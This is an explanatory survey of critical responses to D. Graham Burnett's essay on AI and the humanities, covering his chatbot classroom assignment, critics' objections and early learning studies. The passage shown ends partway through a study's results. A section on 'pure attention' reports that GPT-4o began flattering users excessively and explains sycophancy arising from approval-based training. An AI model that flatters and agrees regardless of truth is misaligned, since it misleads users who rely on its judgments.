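# Responses to D. Graham Burnett's essay on AI and the humanities

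## What Burnett's essay says

The New Yorker published D. Graham Burnett's essay "Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?" on 26 April 2025. Burnett, a historian of science at Princeton University, asks what remains for teachers and scholars of history, literature and philosophy once a computer program can write a student's paper or summarise a shelf of books. He argues that much of what university humanities departments now do will lose its point, that this is less of a loss than it sounds, and that teaching can recover an older purpose.

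Burnett came to the question through the study of attention. Henry Moses (2025) outlines Burnett's career in *D. Graham Burnett*, an interview for the magazine November. Burnett trained as an experimental dancer, took a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, did early work on maps and colonialism, and from the mid-2010s turned to what he calls "attention activism". He helped to found the Strother School of Radical Attention, a non-profit school that opposes the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, usually to advertisers. A free app earns more the longer its users look at it, so its makers have a strong reason to learn what holds each user's gaze. Burnett calls this "human fracking", after the forcing of oil and gas out of rock with high-pressure fluid. The excitement about AI in the essay therefore comes from a declared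 opponent of much of the technology industry.

These programs are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which let a person converse with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on vast amounts of text, split into fragments, to predict each fragment from the ones before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the fragment that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good conversation. To answer a question, the model calculates probabilities for the next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and had a hundred million users within two months, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*.

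Burnett makes claims about what AI systems can do, what should happen in classrooms, and the future of scholarship. These claims are independent, so a reader can find the systems impressive and the teaching advice useless, or dismiss the systems and still share Burnett's idea of what the humanities are for.

### What the machines can do

Burnett bases his case for the machines on his own trials of them. At a scholarly talk on a rare illuminated manuscript, he found the speaker, an eminent specialist, hard to follow, so he opened ChatGPT and asked it about the manuscript. It told him what scholars knew about the document and how they had interpreted it. He conceded that the information was surely imperfect, as information from people is too, but judged it much better than the lecture. This is one listener's judgment of one disappointing talk, and a clear explanation can contain errors that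 only a specialist would catch.

A second trial is better evidence, because Burnett knew the material thoroughly. His course "Attention and Modernity: Mind, Media, and the Senses" has a 900-page packet of readings that runs from Augustine's *Confessions* to untranslated German writing on eighteenth-century aesthetics. He gave all of it to NotebookLM, a free Google tool, which generated a 32-minute podcast with two synthetic hosts while he made dinner. Parts of it struck him as "middlebrow", with platitudes about how history shows that things change. But it also made sense of some very difficult texts and connected Kant's theory of the sublime with present-day advertising. As he listened, Burnett raised its grade from an A-minus to an A. He also tried a chatbot built on his own course material and found it "uncanny" to question a version of himself. He wrote that the answers were not his but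 were good enough to get his attention.

From such experiences he concludes that he can now discuss any topic he cares about, from agnotology (the study of how ignorance arises) to zoosemiotics (the study of how animals communicate), with a system that has "Ph.D.-level competence" in all of them. The scholarly books on his shelves have begun to look to him like archaeological artefacts, inefficient and quirky in the paths they take. Instead of searching through them, he can assemble a "book" that fits his questions as he goes.

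Burnett limits his claim that the systems are competent. He writes that they work by probabilistic prediction, know nothing in any meaningful sense, and do not feel. His claim is therefore about the quality of the text they produce, and he can make it without supposing that they are conscious. It is harder to say whether his more rapturous passages keep to that distinction.

### The chatbot assignment

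Burnett complains that universities carry on as if nothing had happened. One Princeton department drafted a policy against AI that, read literally, would have stopped its own faculty from setting assignments about AI, though the department later revised it. Outside reviewers urged the history department to deal with the disruption to its teaching and research, and the department received the advice coolly. Burnett calls it "simply, madness" to forbid students the tools and teach as before, and he does not expect the approach to last.

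Princeton had no blanket ban on AI. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* describes a policy that gave professors as much flexibility as possible. It also quotes Meredith Martin, a professor of English, on students who feared punishment because they did not know what the rules allowed. That uncertainty could keep students as quiet about AI as a ban would.

Burnett instead asked students in the attention course to have a conversation with a chatbot about the history of attention, cut the text to four pages and hand it in. He reasoned that by then they understood the topic well enough to explore what the system could do with it, and that they would experience first-hand what he regards as the attention economy's "killer app". This is an infinitely patient artificial pseudo-person, informed about everyone, which he expects companies to use to extract money from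 the people who talk to it. Some call the coming business the "intimacy economy", but Burnett thinks "human fracking" is closer to the truth.

One student, Ceci, based a conversation on the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits. The *Exercises* are a programme of prayer and guided meditation, and in a course on attention they count as a way to train it. Participants picture sacred scenes with all their senses and notice what the scenes stir in them, which makes the *Exercises* a hard subject for a program with no body or memories of its own. Another student asked whether the chatbot could experience beauty in music. It replied that it could not, but that it had a great deal of information about how people had tried to describe that experience. A third student told the chatbot to pretend that it could reflect on its own thinking. It responded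 by asking whether the student would exchange messy human attention for something more stable, or whether the mess was part of what gave that attention meaning.

After the assignment, Jordan told Burnett that nobody had ever paid such "pure attention" to her and her questions. Because the machine was not a person, she felt no responsibility for it and no pressure to please it, which she found freeing. Her discovery was awkward for a course about the capture of attention, because the patience that moved her is a feature of a commercial product, and Burnett expects companies to exploit it.

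Burnett writes that reading the papers on his living-room couch was "the most profound experience of my teaching career". He felt he was watching the birth of a new kind of creature and a generation's first encounter with it. His evidence is a set of transcripts that able students had already cut down to their best four pages, so readers can learn from it how good such a conversation may become, but little about how good one usually is.

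The class discussion that followed is the essay's turning point. A student named Diego said the exercise had left him "more and more hopeless" because he could not see what to do with his life if machines could do anything he could, faster and with more knowledge. Julia, a senior in the history department, said she had felt the same at first but had then thought of the sublime, which the class had read about in Immanuel Kant.

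In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant describes the sublime as a feeling with two stages. A person who watches a storm at sea from a safe place, or looks at a mountain range, first feels small, because the imagination cannot take in the size or because the body would be helpless against the force. Then the feeling turns into a kind of exaltation, as the person discovers that nothing in the scene can match the power of reason. With reason, a person can conceive of the infinite, which is greater than any mountain, and can hold to a moral principle under any physical threat. Julia applied this to the chatbot. She said that AI is a tsunami, but that it is not her, does not know what it is to be her, and "can't touch my me-ness".

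Burnett calls this the right answer, but the analogy is looser than he allows. Kant's storms do not reason, so the onlooker can safely retreat to reason. Diego, however, was troubled that a machine had done intellectual work well, so Julia has to retreat further, from what a mind can do to what it is like to be one. Her answer addresses the fear that a machine could replace her as a person, but it does not tell Diego how to earn a living. Burnett also endorses it more than he argues for it.

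### What remains for the humanities

For a long time, the college essay showed teachers what students thought and made students read something first. Now that a chatbot can write the essay, students no longer have to do that reading. Burnett concludes that teachers can no longer make students read or write, and can only "give them work they want to do" and help them to want it.

He supports this with a definition of education from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, "the non-coercive rearranging of desire". On this definition, a student who has learned to read poetry has gained more than information about poems, because she now wants something new and spends her time differently as a result. "Rearranging" gives the teacher a role, since students do not arrive with the right desires. "Non-coercive" rules out force, and grades and compulsory papers are at least partly force. The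 definition lets Burnett treat the collapse of compulsion as something of a gift, because in his view compulsion never educated anyone. A sceptic can accept the definition and still think that some students come to love a subject only after a teacher has made them study it.

Burnett's boldest forecast is that within five years it will make little sense for historians to keep writing traditional monographs, book-length studies of a single subject. He predicts that nobody will read them and that machines will be able to generate them endlessly. These predictions are separate, because a machine's ability to write a sound monograph would not in itself deprive human monographs of readers, and scholarly books could lose their readers for reasons that have little to do with machines.

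Burnett's calm about automation depends on his low opinion of much humanities scholarship, which he holds for reasons other than his forecast. He thinks that for some seventy years the humanities have imitated the sciences and devoted themselves to "knowledge production", scholarship that aims to add true statements about texts, objects and the past. In the interview with Moses, he grants that such work is worthy but finds the results often "pretty dull". He says that producing knowledge has only ever seemed to him "a kind of MacGuffin", a film-maker's term for an object that keeps a plot moving but hardly matters in itself. A historian who values knowing what happened in a given town in 1640 for its own sake can accept all of Burnett's predictions and still find nothing in them to celebrate.

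On whether the new machines herald the end of the humanities, Burnett writes, "In one sense, absolutely," meaning the humanities as a producer of knowledge. He wants them to return instead to the questions of how to live, what to do and how to face death. Research cannot settle these questions, he argues, because the answers are not facts to be discovered. Each person has to work them out by living, and a machine cannot do that for anyone. This is a version of the view of education as formation, which holds that education exists to shape the student as a person, not to produce essays or findings.

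### Who answered

Most of the replies are short opinion pieces, and several came within weeks. Stephen Fitzpatrick welcomed the essay in *Can the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, on the newsletter fitzyhistory. The historian Benjamin Breen (2025) defended its central point, with reservations, in *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, published on the newsletter Res Obscura on 7 May. Auguste Meyrat (2025) attacked it from an English teacher's standpoint in *The Humanities Will Survive AI, But Only If Teachers Let It*, published in The Stream, a Christian outlet, on 15 May. Hannah Botsis (2025) wrote warmly of the assignment in *Artificial Intelligence needs more than code*, published in South Africa's Daily Maverick on 10 June. In *Teaching Humanities in the AI Era*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg questioned how widely the teaching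 advice would apply. *ChatGPT Is a Gimmick*, by a part-time writing teacher in The Hedgehog Review, rejected both the technology and Burnett's wonder at it. Later in 2025, the editors of the magazine n+1 placed the essay in a genre they named the "AI-and-I essay", in *Large Language Muddle*, which Truthdig also carried. Burnett (2026) looked back on the essay in *Style Wars*, published in Public Seminar on 3 November 2026, and recalled one reader who had found hope in it and another who called him "a herald of death".

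## Was Burnett too impressed by the machines?

*Large Language Muddle*, an n+1 editorial reprinted by Truthdig, makes the fullest case that Burnett was too impressed by the machines. It counts more than a dozen New Yorker pieces between April and July 2025 on generative AI and the dangers it poses to literacy, education and thought. It calls the genre the AI-and-I essay, because the writer tries out a chatbot and reflects on the experience in the first person. Burnett's essay is one of several examples, and the editors object to the pattern more than to any single author.

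As the editors describe these essays, the writer starts with alarming facts about students, adds stories from friends and colleagues, and then tries a chatbot. "Here the tone starts to change," they write. Hua Hsu, a New Yorker writer, gets a scheduling task done so fast that he begins to understand "the intoxication of hyper-efficiency". Burnett listens to his podcast and gives it an A. The writer then moves from a useful result to a claim about history. Burnett ranks AI above every other intellectual upheaval of the last hundred years, and others see the end of the 500-year age of print. Next, the writer looks for something people have and machines lack, and settles on imperfection: doubt, risk and failure. "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" the editors ask. They think a writer who defends people by listing their shortcomings has half invited the machines to succeed, and so the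 essays end in "cowed resignation, awed acquiescence".

Burnett fits the middle of this pattern better than the end. He moves from a few evenings with Google's and OpenAI's software to a claim about a whole century. But the editors take their examples of the appeal to imperfection from Hsu, Joshua Rothman, Meghan O'Rourke and the psychologist Paul Bloom, and none from Burnett. Julia, the student whose answer he endorses, bases her worth on having an inner life, not on making mistakes. Burnett is resigned to the spread of the technology and the decline of much academic research, but hopeful about what humanities teachers can do next.

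### Resignation and refusal

The editors object to resignation because it benefits AI companies, which, they argue, spend a great deal of money to make acceptance look like the only plausible response. They write that "when we give in, we join the sales force," because a writer who tells readers that the change is unstoppable repeats the industry's own message.

The editors add an economic argument taken from Marx, who used the term "dead labor" for past work stored up in the means of production. In a chatbot, this is all the writing in the training data and the engineers' work. Users then contribute unpaid work when they refine prompts, check sources and interpret replies, and their use helps the companies raise their next round of investment. On this view, even Burnett's A helped Google a little, since the editors hold that to grade an AI-generated essay is to "accord it a kind of dignity".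 They also object to the water and energy that data centres consume to make text that the editors consider as disposable as single-use plastic.

The editors offer no evidence that magazine essays change how fast universities or companies adopt AI. Still, believing that AI's spread is inevitable can help make it so, because people who expect to lose do not bargain over terms. The editors' best example is the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, which went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from replacing writers with AI or requiring them to use it. Writers who thought AI was unstoppable would have had little reason to ask for those terms.

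The editors propose refusing AI. They want editors and teachers to read closely enough to tell human writing from a chatbot's. They say magazines should publish no AI-generated work and no "mealymouthed essays" about the temptation to produce it, and should turn down partnerships such as Ember, the Washington Post's AI writing coach. They consider students overdisciplined already, so instead of punishment they suggest handwritten exams, in-class writing and one-to-one tutoring. They also want AI use to be shameful, writing that "you should feel bad for using AI." They accept the label Luddite and cite Gavin Mueller, who argues in his history of the machine-breaking weavers that their real enemy was the industrial order that used machines against them.

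One of their teaching ideas is surprisingly close to Burnett's. They imagine a first-year course in "practical criticism", the method of close reading associated with the critic I. A. Richards, in which students would learn to tell artificial writing from real prose. Like Burnett's chatbot assignment, the course would ask students to read machine-made text carefully. But the editors have decided in advance that students should find "plywood prose" and "threadbare platitudes", while Burnett left his students free to be impressed.

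### The stall that did not come

The editors predicted in 2025 that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". But improvement continued, and by September 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6 Astra. Henry Oliver (2026), in *AI and the future of the humanities*, described trying the model on a question in literary history. He had read that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside the work of Adam Smith, and he doubted it. He spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra about the phrase, other thinkers and *Sense and Sensibility*, and came away "a little depressed at the inevitability of LLM dominance in this area". He also mentioned that mathematicians revolted against AI that month, which would have been unlikely if the technology had stalled.

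Three-quarters of an hour on one phrase is too little to count as a measurement, and Oliver grants that some of the primary texts will still be worth reading. But he raises a problem for refusing AI that the n+1 editors do not answer. People often defend human scholarship by saying that readers want to know what people think. Oliver partly shares that wish, but he also wants to know the truth about how writers used a phrase between 1750 and 1800. He asks how long scholars will be able to choose not to know more of that truth if AI can supply it.

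The failed forecast weakens part of the editors' case. They tell their allies to attack AI as "the weak, narrow, crude machine", which becomes less persuasive as the machine improves. Their advice to rely on a trained ear also becomes harder to follow, as they foresaw. Their prediction that the AI bubble will burst could still come true, since investors can overpay for a technology that works. Their objections to private ownership, unpaid labour and waste do not depend on AI writing badly.

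Sonja Drimmer goes further and treats the quality of the output as irrelevant. She is a medievalist and art historian, and UMass (2025) reports that she criticised the "empty rhetoric" used to promote generative AI for art-historical research in Artforum's April 2025 issue, before Burnett's essay came out. Drimmer (2026), in *Burning Down the House & Marveling at How the Fire Helps Us*, responds to two scholars who used Claude and other chatbots to generate a short story for the journal Daedalus. She has not read the story and says she will not. She is concerned that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences put a biography of the story's invented author on its website without saying on that page that the author was fictional. Real publications named in the biography then had to deal with people who thought they also published machine-made stories. Drimmer argues that once an institution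 mixes simulated people into its communications, everyone has reason to doubt the rest of what it issues, a problem that a better model would only make worse.

Drimmer objects to scholars who present the algorithm as "an otherness that aids in self-knowledge", which fairly describes what Julia did with Kant. But Drimmer is writing about research, not teaching, and she does not name Burnett. The particular harm in the Daedalus case did not arise in Burnett's classroom, where everyone knew which words came from a machine.

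Stephen Fitzpatrick, on fitzyhistory, thinks the critics are the ones who need to explain themselves. He argues that when AI fails at a task, they cite the failure as proof of a fundamental limit, and when it later succeeds, they decide the task was never very important. He adds that they demand perfection from chatbots while university libraries are full of books with mistakes in them. Fitzpatrick names nobody who has moved the standard like this, and there can be honest reasons to move it. For example, someone who believed that only an attentive reader could summarise a difficult book learns something about summaries when a program produces a good one. The charge does not apply to Drimmer, whose complaint would stand even if the story were a masterpiece. It is a bigger problem for the n+1 editors, who based part of their case on the machine's crudeness.

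Breen defends a smaller claim. He suspects that many of his fellow historians disliked Burnett's essay, but he agrees "wholeheartedly" with what he takes to be its central point, which is that generative AI has already transformed the humanities and that nobody can dismiss this as hype, not that the technology is "inherently good." He points to the translation and classification of old texts and to historians who can now write their own software without training as programmers. Oliver's experience a year later supports him. Breen's position is also compatible with much of the opposition, because a person can accept that the change is real and still fight it.

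### What Burnett's trials could show

Auguste Meyrat makes a simpler complaint, calling the basis of Burnett's position "almost entirely subjective" and describing much of the essay as stories of Burnett "noodling around with AI". That is accurate, since Burnett ran no test and was the only judge of the results. One good podcast from a 900-page packet proves that the tool can make one, but not how often it does so. Such anecdotes fall well short of supporting "Ph.D.-level competence" in every subject he cares about. RealClearBooks' *What if AI Just Makes Everyone Really Boring?*, published the week after the essay, credits the essay's first half with an interesting look at how students and administrators were trying to outmanoeuvre one another, which other people can at least check.

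Meyrat is less convincing about the chatbot built on Burnett's course material. Burnett wrote that its answers were not him. Meyrat replies that "the answers were him", because the program took Burnett's content and made a facsimile that could respond to prompts. Meyrat is right about where the ideas came from. But to answer a question Burnett never wrote about, a program has to select from his material, combine it and put it into new sentences, which copying does not require. The origin of an answer also does not determine whether it is any good.

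Adrian Ivakhiv, an environmental scholar who recommends Burnett's essay to everyone as a "first read" on AI and the humanities, had a similar encounter with a version of himself. In *The letter A and the pronoun I*, Ivakhiv (2025) describes discussing a book in progress with ChatGPT. Almost at once it made suggestions he might have expected from an intelligent friend who knew his work well, such as short "ecological meditations" between the parts and diagrams of "affective flows". He found this exhilarating and disturbing, and began to wonder what the point was of being himself if he was so easy to duplicate. His examples also give some support to Meyrat, since interludes and diagrams would suit a great many academic books, and much of what made the advice feel personal was vocabulary that could have come from Ivakhiv's own writing.

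A commenter on a technology forum raised a related objection, that AI's answers impress people until they ask about a subject in which they are experts. The commenter compared the machine to Max Planck's driver, who in an old story has heard the physicist's lecture so often that he can deliver it himself, but cannot answer a question from the audience. Another commenter replied that this had been true a few years earlier and that the answers kept getting better. The first commenter's objection fits the manuscript lecture, where Burnett was an outsider, but not the podcast, because he had chosen the readings and taught them for years.

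Breen's experiments with teaching games show that an expert can catch an AI program's errors and help prevent them. In his first game, the player is an apothecary in 1680s Mexico City who treats patients with real recipes from the period. In one session, Breen sailed to England as a ship's surgeon, where the reclusive Isaac Newton was delighted to have him in for tea. The scene was plausible, but a historian would know it was absurd. Breen then set a second game on one of the Galápagos Islands in 1835 and tied it to places and animals from Darwin's writings, so the program invented less. Burnett, who listened while washing up, was well placed to notice gross mistakes about his readings but not to check details.

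Another forum commenter accepted that the podcast was good of its kind but had a low opinion of that kind of work. The hosts had linked Kant to a 2013 Volvo commercial with Jean-Claude Van Damme, and the commenter considered such connections clever nonsense of the sort that humanities professors reward, so an A from one of them proved little. This objection is more a prejudice about the humanities than an argument, but it exposes a real gap, since Burnett never states what standard he was grading by. A different commenter proposed a far better test than anything in the essay, a blind comparison in which people who read and care about scholarly books would try to tell human ones from machine-made ones.

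### The creature on the page

Burnett is open to the charge of anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating something nonhuman as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions, because of a passage that both Breen and Fitzpatrick quote. He writes of reading his students' transcripts, "I felt I was watching a new kind of creature being born", one that was "part sibling, part rival, part careless child-god". But he also writes that these systems know nothing in any meaningful sense and certainly do not feel.

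The statements are consistent, because one reports a feeling and the other describes a mechanism. A stick standing in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Burnett writes "I felt" and admits that he is not sure how to describe the experience. He is less careful when he supports his claim that the systems only guess at patterns by remarking that they keep saying so themselves. If a program knows nothing, it is not a reliable source on how it works. The systems produce the disclaimer because their training made such sentences likely.

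The linguist Emily Bender, whose phrase "stochastic parrots" the n+1 editors borrow, offers an explanation of why fluent text can feel like company. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture that does not discuss Burnett, Bender (2026) argues that meaning is not in the text alone. In one of her examples, a man wondering whether to take his umbrella asks if it is raining. When the other speaker says yes, he concludes that he has been advised to take it, but the speaker denies having said so. Both understood the sentence, and the man inferred that the speaker intended to advise him. People make the same kind of inference about absent writers, and so they "project a model of mind" onto any text they read. On Bender's account, a language model has learned only patterns in the form of language, so readers of its output imagine a mind that was never there, as Burnett may have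 done on his couch.

Bender considers the habit harmful. She quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that talking about machines in human terms goes together with talking about people in mechanical ones. The warning fits Burnett badly, since he uses the encounter to insist on what people have and machines lack. He and Bender largely agree about how the systems work but disagree about what to do. Bender urges humanities scholars to resist any call to use AI in teaching or research, whereas Burnett thinks students can learn from the illusion by meeting it directly. A commenter on Fitzpatrick's newsletter put the case for Burnett well by arguing that language models are a reliable source of "genuinely uncanny experience", which might have great value in teaching. The same commenter then began to base policy on the illusion, calling the models "potential allies" that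 humanists should help to shape by writing for their training data.

A commenter on the technology forum raised the opposite objection, that Burnett's argument about the end of knowledge production assumes future language models will never become persons. If they did, scholars would have to compete for work with a new population of more capable colleagues. Others replied that there is no evidence that the models are persons, that a model does nothing between requests, and that people anthropomorphise all sorts of things. The first commenter agreed that no present system is a person and was asking only about future ones. The objection has some force against a five-year forecast, but it is speculative and gives no reason to doubt what Burnett says about the machines his students used.

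### "Pure attention"

Jordan's remark about "pure attention" is the most moving testimony in the essay, but a chatbot's attention differs from a person's. A person who listens for an hour gives up time they could have spent on something else, and they may get bored or disagree. A chatbot runs the same kind of calculation for everyone, so its patience is not special to any one user. Companies also shape its manner by training it with ratings that reward replies people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy.

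At about the time the essay appeared, OpenAI's model GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. Breen reports that the company's first fix was new English prose in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. One of the other causes he mentions is the priority given to feedback from a "thumbs up" button. Breen tells the story to show that engineers now need a humanist's sense of language. He does not connect it with Jordan, but it bears on her remark because it shows that a company can change how a chatbot treats people by rewriting a few sentences or giving users' approval a different weight.

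None of this proves that the chatbot flattered Jordan. She spoke of attention and of her relief at not having to please anyone, and did not mention praise. A flatterer behaves differently from a patient listener only when the speaker is wrong, and a transcript that a student has cut down to the best four pages is unlikely to include such moments.

Ivakhiv calls Burnett's warning that companies will exploit such attention "spot-on". He still felt himself being drawn into a relationship with ChatGPT, "body chemicals and all", while he worried about the energy each prompt consumed. He loves Burnett's class exercises but concedes that those who think such engagement "already gives up the game" may be right.

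## Would his approach work for other students?

Burnett advises giving students work they want to do. In a response on Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg asked his fellow philosophers whether they had ever tried this, and answered for them: "Only every semester since you started teaching?" Their students still hand in chatbot essays. Weinberg suspects that Burnett's assignment went well because of conditions few other teachers have.

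### Princeton and everywhere else

Weinberg points out that more than 99 per cent of American undergraduates attend less elite institutions than Princeton, and he thinks Princeton's students are unusually knowledgeable and motivated. Burnett's class also seems to have been small. In a small class, students expect to discuss their projects face to face, which encourages them to work hard and makes faking riskier. A lecturer with 240 students, or with three other courses that term, can rarely hold such discussions. Weinberg adds that phones put friends and entertainment within reach, that many students want only the degree, and that a student with a paid job may find it rational to use a chatbot to save time. He cites no data, but most of this is common experience among teachers, and Burnett's essay does not address it.

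Jake Wright, who answered in the comments, teaches at a public campus devoted entirely to health sciences. He teaches the equivalent of seven courses a year, with 35 students in each section of his ethics class, none of whom can major or minor in philosophy. Wright says that learning research supports projects that students find meaningful, though he names no study, and he describes two of his own projects. In the ethics course, students write an "Apology", using what they have learned to set out their own view of a flourishing life. Students in his course on the ethics and politics of abortion were preparing a gallery display about different eras of abortion in the United States.

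Wright combines these projects with contract grading. At the start of the term, each student proposes a grade and the steps that will earn it. Wright approves the plan or sends it back for changes, and a student who completes the steps gets the grade. He marks individual assignments pass or fail and lets students revise them, so they pay attention to his comments instead of worrying about whether they'll get an A or a B. He reports that students taught this way seem much less inclined to use AI, because they want to say something of their own. The method makes a lot of extra work for him, and his report includes no comparison with a conventional class. Still, his experience is evidence against the claim that only teachers at places like Princeton can do this.

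Wright's experience supports the principle of giving students work they care about, but it offers less support for Burnett's own assignment. When another commenter asked how to use chatbots in class ethically, Wright advised against using them at all. He considers them "deeply immoral" because companies trained them on other people's work without consent. His experience suggests that a teacher can follow the principle without a chatbot.

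Other teachers at less privileged institutions do use AI in their teaching. A graduate student who teaches critical thinking at San Francisco State University commented on Breen's essay that they had redesigned an entire class as something like "an obstacle course with AI". The commenter said that the students mostly wanted to collect as many credits as they could, but had taken to the class. The comment is short and comes from an enthusiastic teacher, who admitted that the class had moved some way from reading Plato.

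Julian, a commenter on Daily Nous, argues that the word "education" covers both instruction and cultivation, and that Burnett is talking only about cultivation. Students in a cultivation course are there because they want to be, and would see no point in telling a chatbot to write both sides of the conversation. Julian says that the average general-education course is instruction, and often coerced. Students treat it as a transaction and will produce whatever the teacher asks for by the easiest means. However clever an AI assignment is, they can paste its instructions into the AI. For these courses, Julian recommends grading work that students do in the room, as mathematics teachers did in response to calculators.

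This directly challenges Burnett's premise that teachers can no longer make students read or write. Teachers can still make students write under supervision, and Princeton itself has since returned to supervised exams. *The AI Nuisance*, a historian's piece for the American Association of University Professors, says professors can keep largely the same methods and goals "with just a few adjustments". But they can no longer treat a take-home essay as proof that a student did the work. That is a serious loss, since a long argument takes more than an hour to write, but it is smaller than the one Burnett describes.

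Julian fears that if nobody can defend the value of instruction, universities will drop it and keep only cultivation, and the humanities will go back to being an "elite pastime". Julian thinks this would be bad for the profession and, following the philosopher John Dewey, bad for democracy. Julian also expects some students to come to like philosophy in a required course and choose more of it later. Without that course, most of the students who study philosophy would be those whose families or schools had already introduced them to it.

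Breen and Fitzpatrick both admire Burnett's essay but worry that AI will widen the gap between students. Breen calls the polarisation of educational outcomes his greatest concern about language models in humanities teaching. He found the Princeton students' responses "extraordinarily thoughtful and creative" and suspects that a social studies class at an underfunded public high school would not produce similar ones. Fitzpatrick, on fitzyhistory, expects AI to widen the gap if students are not trained to use it, and says most teachers are not ready to train them. Neither has evidence beyond his own experience. Breen proposes that teachers build AI tools that suit their own classes, so that schools do not buy low-quality ones from companies. He and two colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz won a federal humanities grant for this kind of work in January 2025, but the Trump administration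 cancelled it in April. They are continuing without the grant, which would be much harder for a teacher at a poor school.

### Writing as a way of thinking

Megan Fritts, a philosopher at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, argues in *A Matter of Words* (The Point, May 2025) that Burnett gives up what forms a student. Fritts sits on two of her university's AI committees. At one meeting, while colleagues were discussing video essays and other substitutes for the paper, she said that students "still need to learn how to write a paper". After an awkward pause, she realised that her colleagues were not sure they agreed.

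Her argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that speaking a language is "part of an activity, or of a form of life". Fritts thinks people develop words because they need to communicate to do things together, and that those words then give them the categories through which they see the world and act in it. She takes a moral version of this point from Alasdair MacIntyre, that people learn what it means to act well by living among speakers who share a set of values. A child who learns the word "promise", for instance, also learns that promises can be broken and that people mind when they are.

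If this is right, people do not form ideas first and then find words for them. Fritts writes that to learn to use language "just is to learn how to think and move ...". She rejects the comparison between chatbots and calculators because a person who skips long division misses much less than one who skips writing. Someone who lets a program describe and argue for them gives up the activity in which the thinking happens. Fritts believes people who live like this will gradually lose their ability to speak for themselves and, with it, their "entire inward lives".

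She concludes that AI must be banned from humanities classrooms. She also wants students to shun it there as a faux pas, much as the n+1 editors want them to feel ashamed of it. She asks humanities professors on AI committees to take a common position and to admit openly that their departments do not exist to make products or raise graduates' earnings.

Fritts and Burnett both believe that the humanities exist to form people, and that departments went wrong when they began to justify themselves by their output. Fritts argues that if essays and books are the goal, universities should expect to replace their authors with machines that are good enough and much cheaper. The two disagree about how formation happens. For Fritts, it happens as a student struggles to put a thought into words, so a machine that supplies the words prevents it. Burnett thinks it can also happen when a student uses the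 machine and discovers what it cannot do. His charge of "madness" does not quite apply to Fritts, because he aimed it at colleagues who would ban the tools and carry on as before, while she wants to ban them and change what the classroom is for.

The last step of Fritts's argument is the weakest. Wittgenstein and MacIntyre help explain how people acquire thought and moral understanding, but an undergraduate already has a language. Fritts would need evidence that the capacity fades without practice to show that a student would lose an inner life by delegating some of her writing, and she offers none. Her argument is also stronger against a chatbot that writes a student's essay than against one that a student argues with. Burnett's assignment required students to write their own half of the conversation. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Should Humanities Faculty Aim to Ban AI from Their Classrooms?*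 (2025) granted that copying a whole essay is inauthentic, but asked how getting an example from ChatGPT differs from getting one from a colleague.

That page drew 114 comments, many from philosophers. Kenny Easwaran proposed that some humanities classes use AI and others exclude it, as some mathematics classes allow calculators and others do not. David Wallace compared AI to the software that physicists use for calculation. Physicists all want students to learn the software, he wrote, but also to understand the algebra first, so they test some of the work without it. He was unsure whether the same compromise would suit philosophy, because nobody yet knew how much AI helps people who can already write and argue.

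Nicolas Delon sympathised with Fritts but thought a department that banned AI completely would not attract enough students to survive. Eric Steinhart went further, saying that any field that fails to incorporate AI will be extinct "very soon", which he later put at 20 to 25 years. He pointed to chess, where players use AI coaches to review their mistakes and get better at playing without them. M. Taylor replied that supporters of AI still had to describe an assignment in which students could use it without letting it do all the work. Steinhart suggested having students train AIs or converse with them, but Taylor noted that a chatbot can also make up a conversation with itself.

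*What If the University Didn't Fear the Machine?* (Minding the Campus, 2025), by a contributor from Babson College, answers Fritts with Babson's own example. The college has an AI lab run by staff from many disciplines, and its new courses include "Writing with Robots". More than half of the faculty have taken part in its training programme. The article agrees with Fritts about the value of the honest student who writes awkwardly but sincerely, but denies that this student needs a room without technology. It does not report whether Babson's efforts have improved students' writing or thinking.

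A ban on AI may be no easier to extend to other colleges than Burnett's assignment. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in the Atlantic that administrators at a small, selective private college can do a lot to limit AI. Orzel, discussing that article in *The Problem of the Bag of Words Is Not Evenly Distributed*, argues that neither the problem nor the solution is evenly distributed. Small classes and residential campuses make it easier both to supervise students and to discuss a transcript with each of them.

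Meyrat, the English teacher who called Burnett's case subjective, makes a blunter version of Fritts's argument. He says students have to read and write to develop their thinking, so a conversation with a chatbot gives them only the illusion of learning. He compares it to learning the guitar by playing *Guitar Hero*, a video game in which players press coloured buttons on a plastic guitar in time with a recorded song. A player can get very good at the game without being able to play a chord. Meyrat would prefer a short essay or a quiz in class. He says the only difference between Burnett's course and one full of cheats is that Burnett requires the plagiarism.

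The comparison fits a student who types a single question and hands in the reply. It is unfair to Burnett's course as a whole, because the exercise came after extensive reading, including the Kant that Julia used to answer Diego. "Plagiarism" is also the wrong word for a transcript that a student openly submits as a conversation with a machine.

### What trials of learning have found

Recent experiments have had conflicting results on whether people learn less when they use a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, to work with or without AI. Under supervision, the students learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay on it. They then took a test without help, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second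 essay, also unaided. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile, and they still had an advantage a week later. Their first essays were little better than the other students', but their unaided second essays were better in style and relevance.

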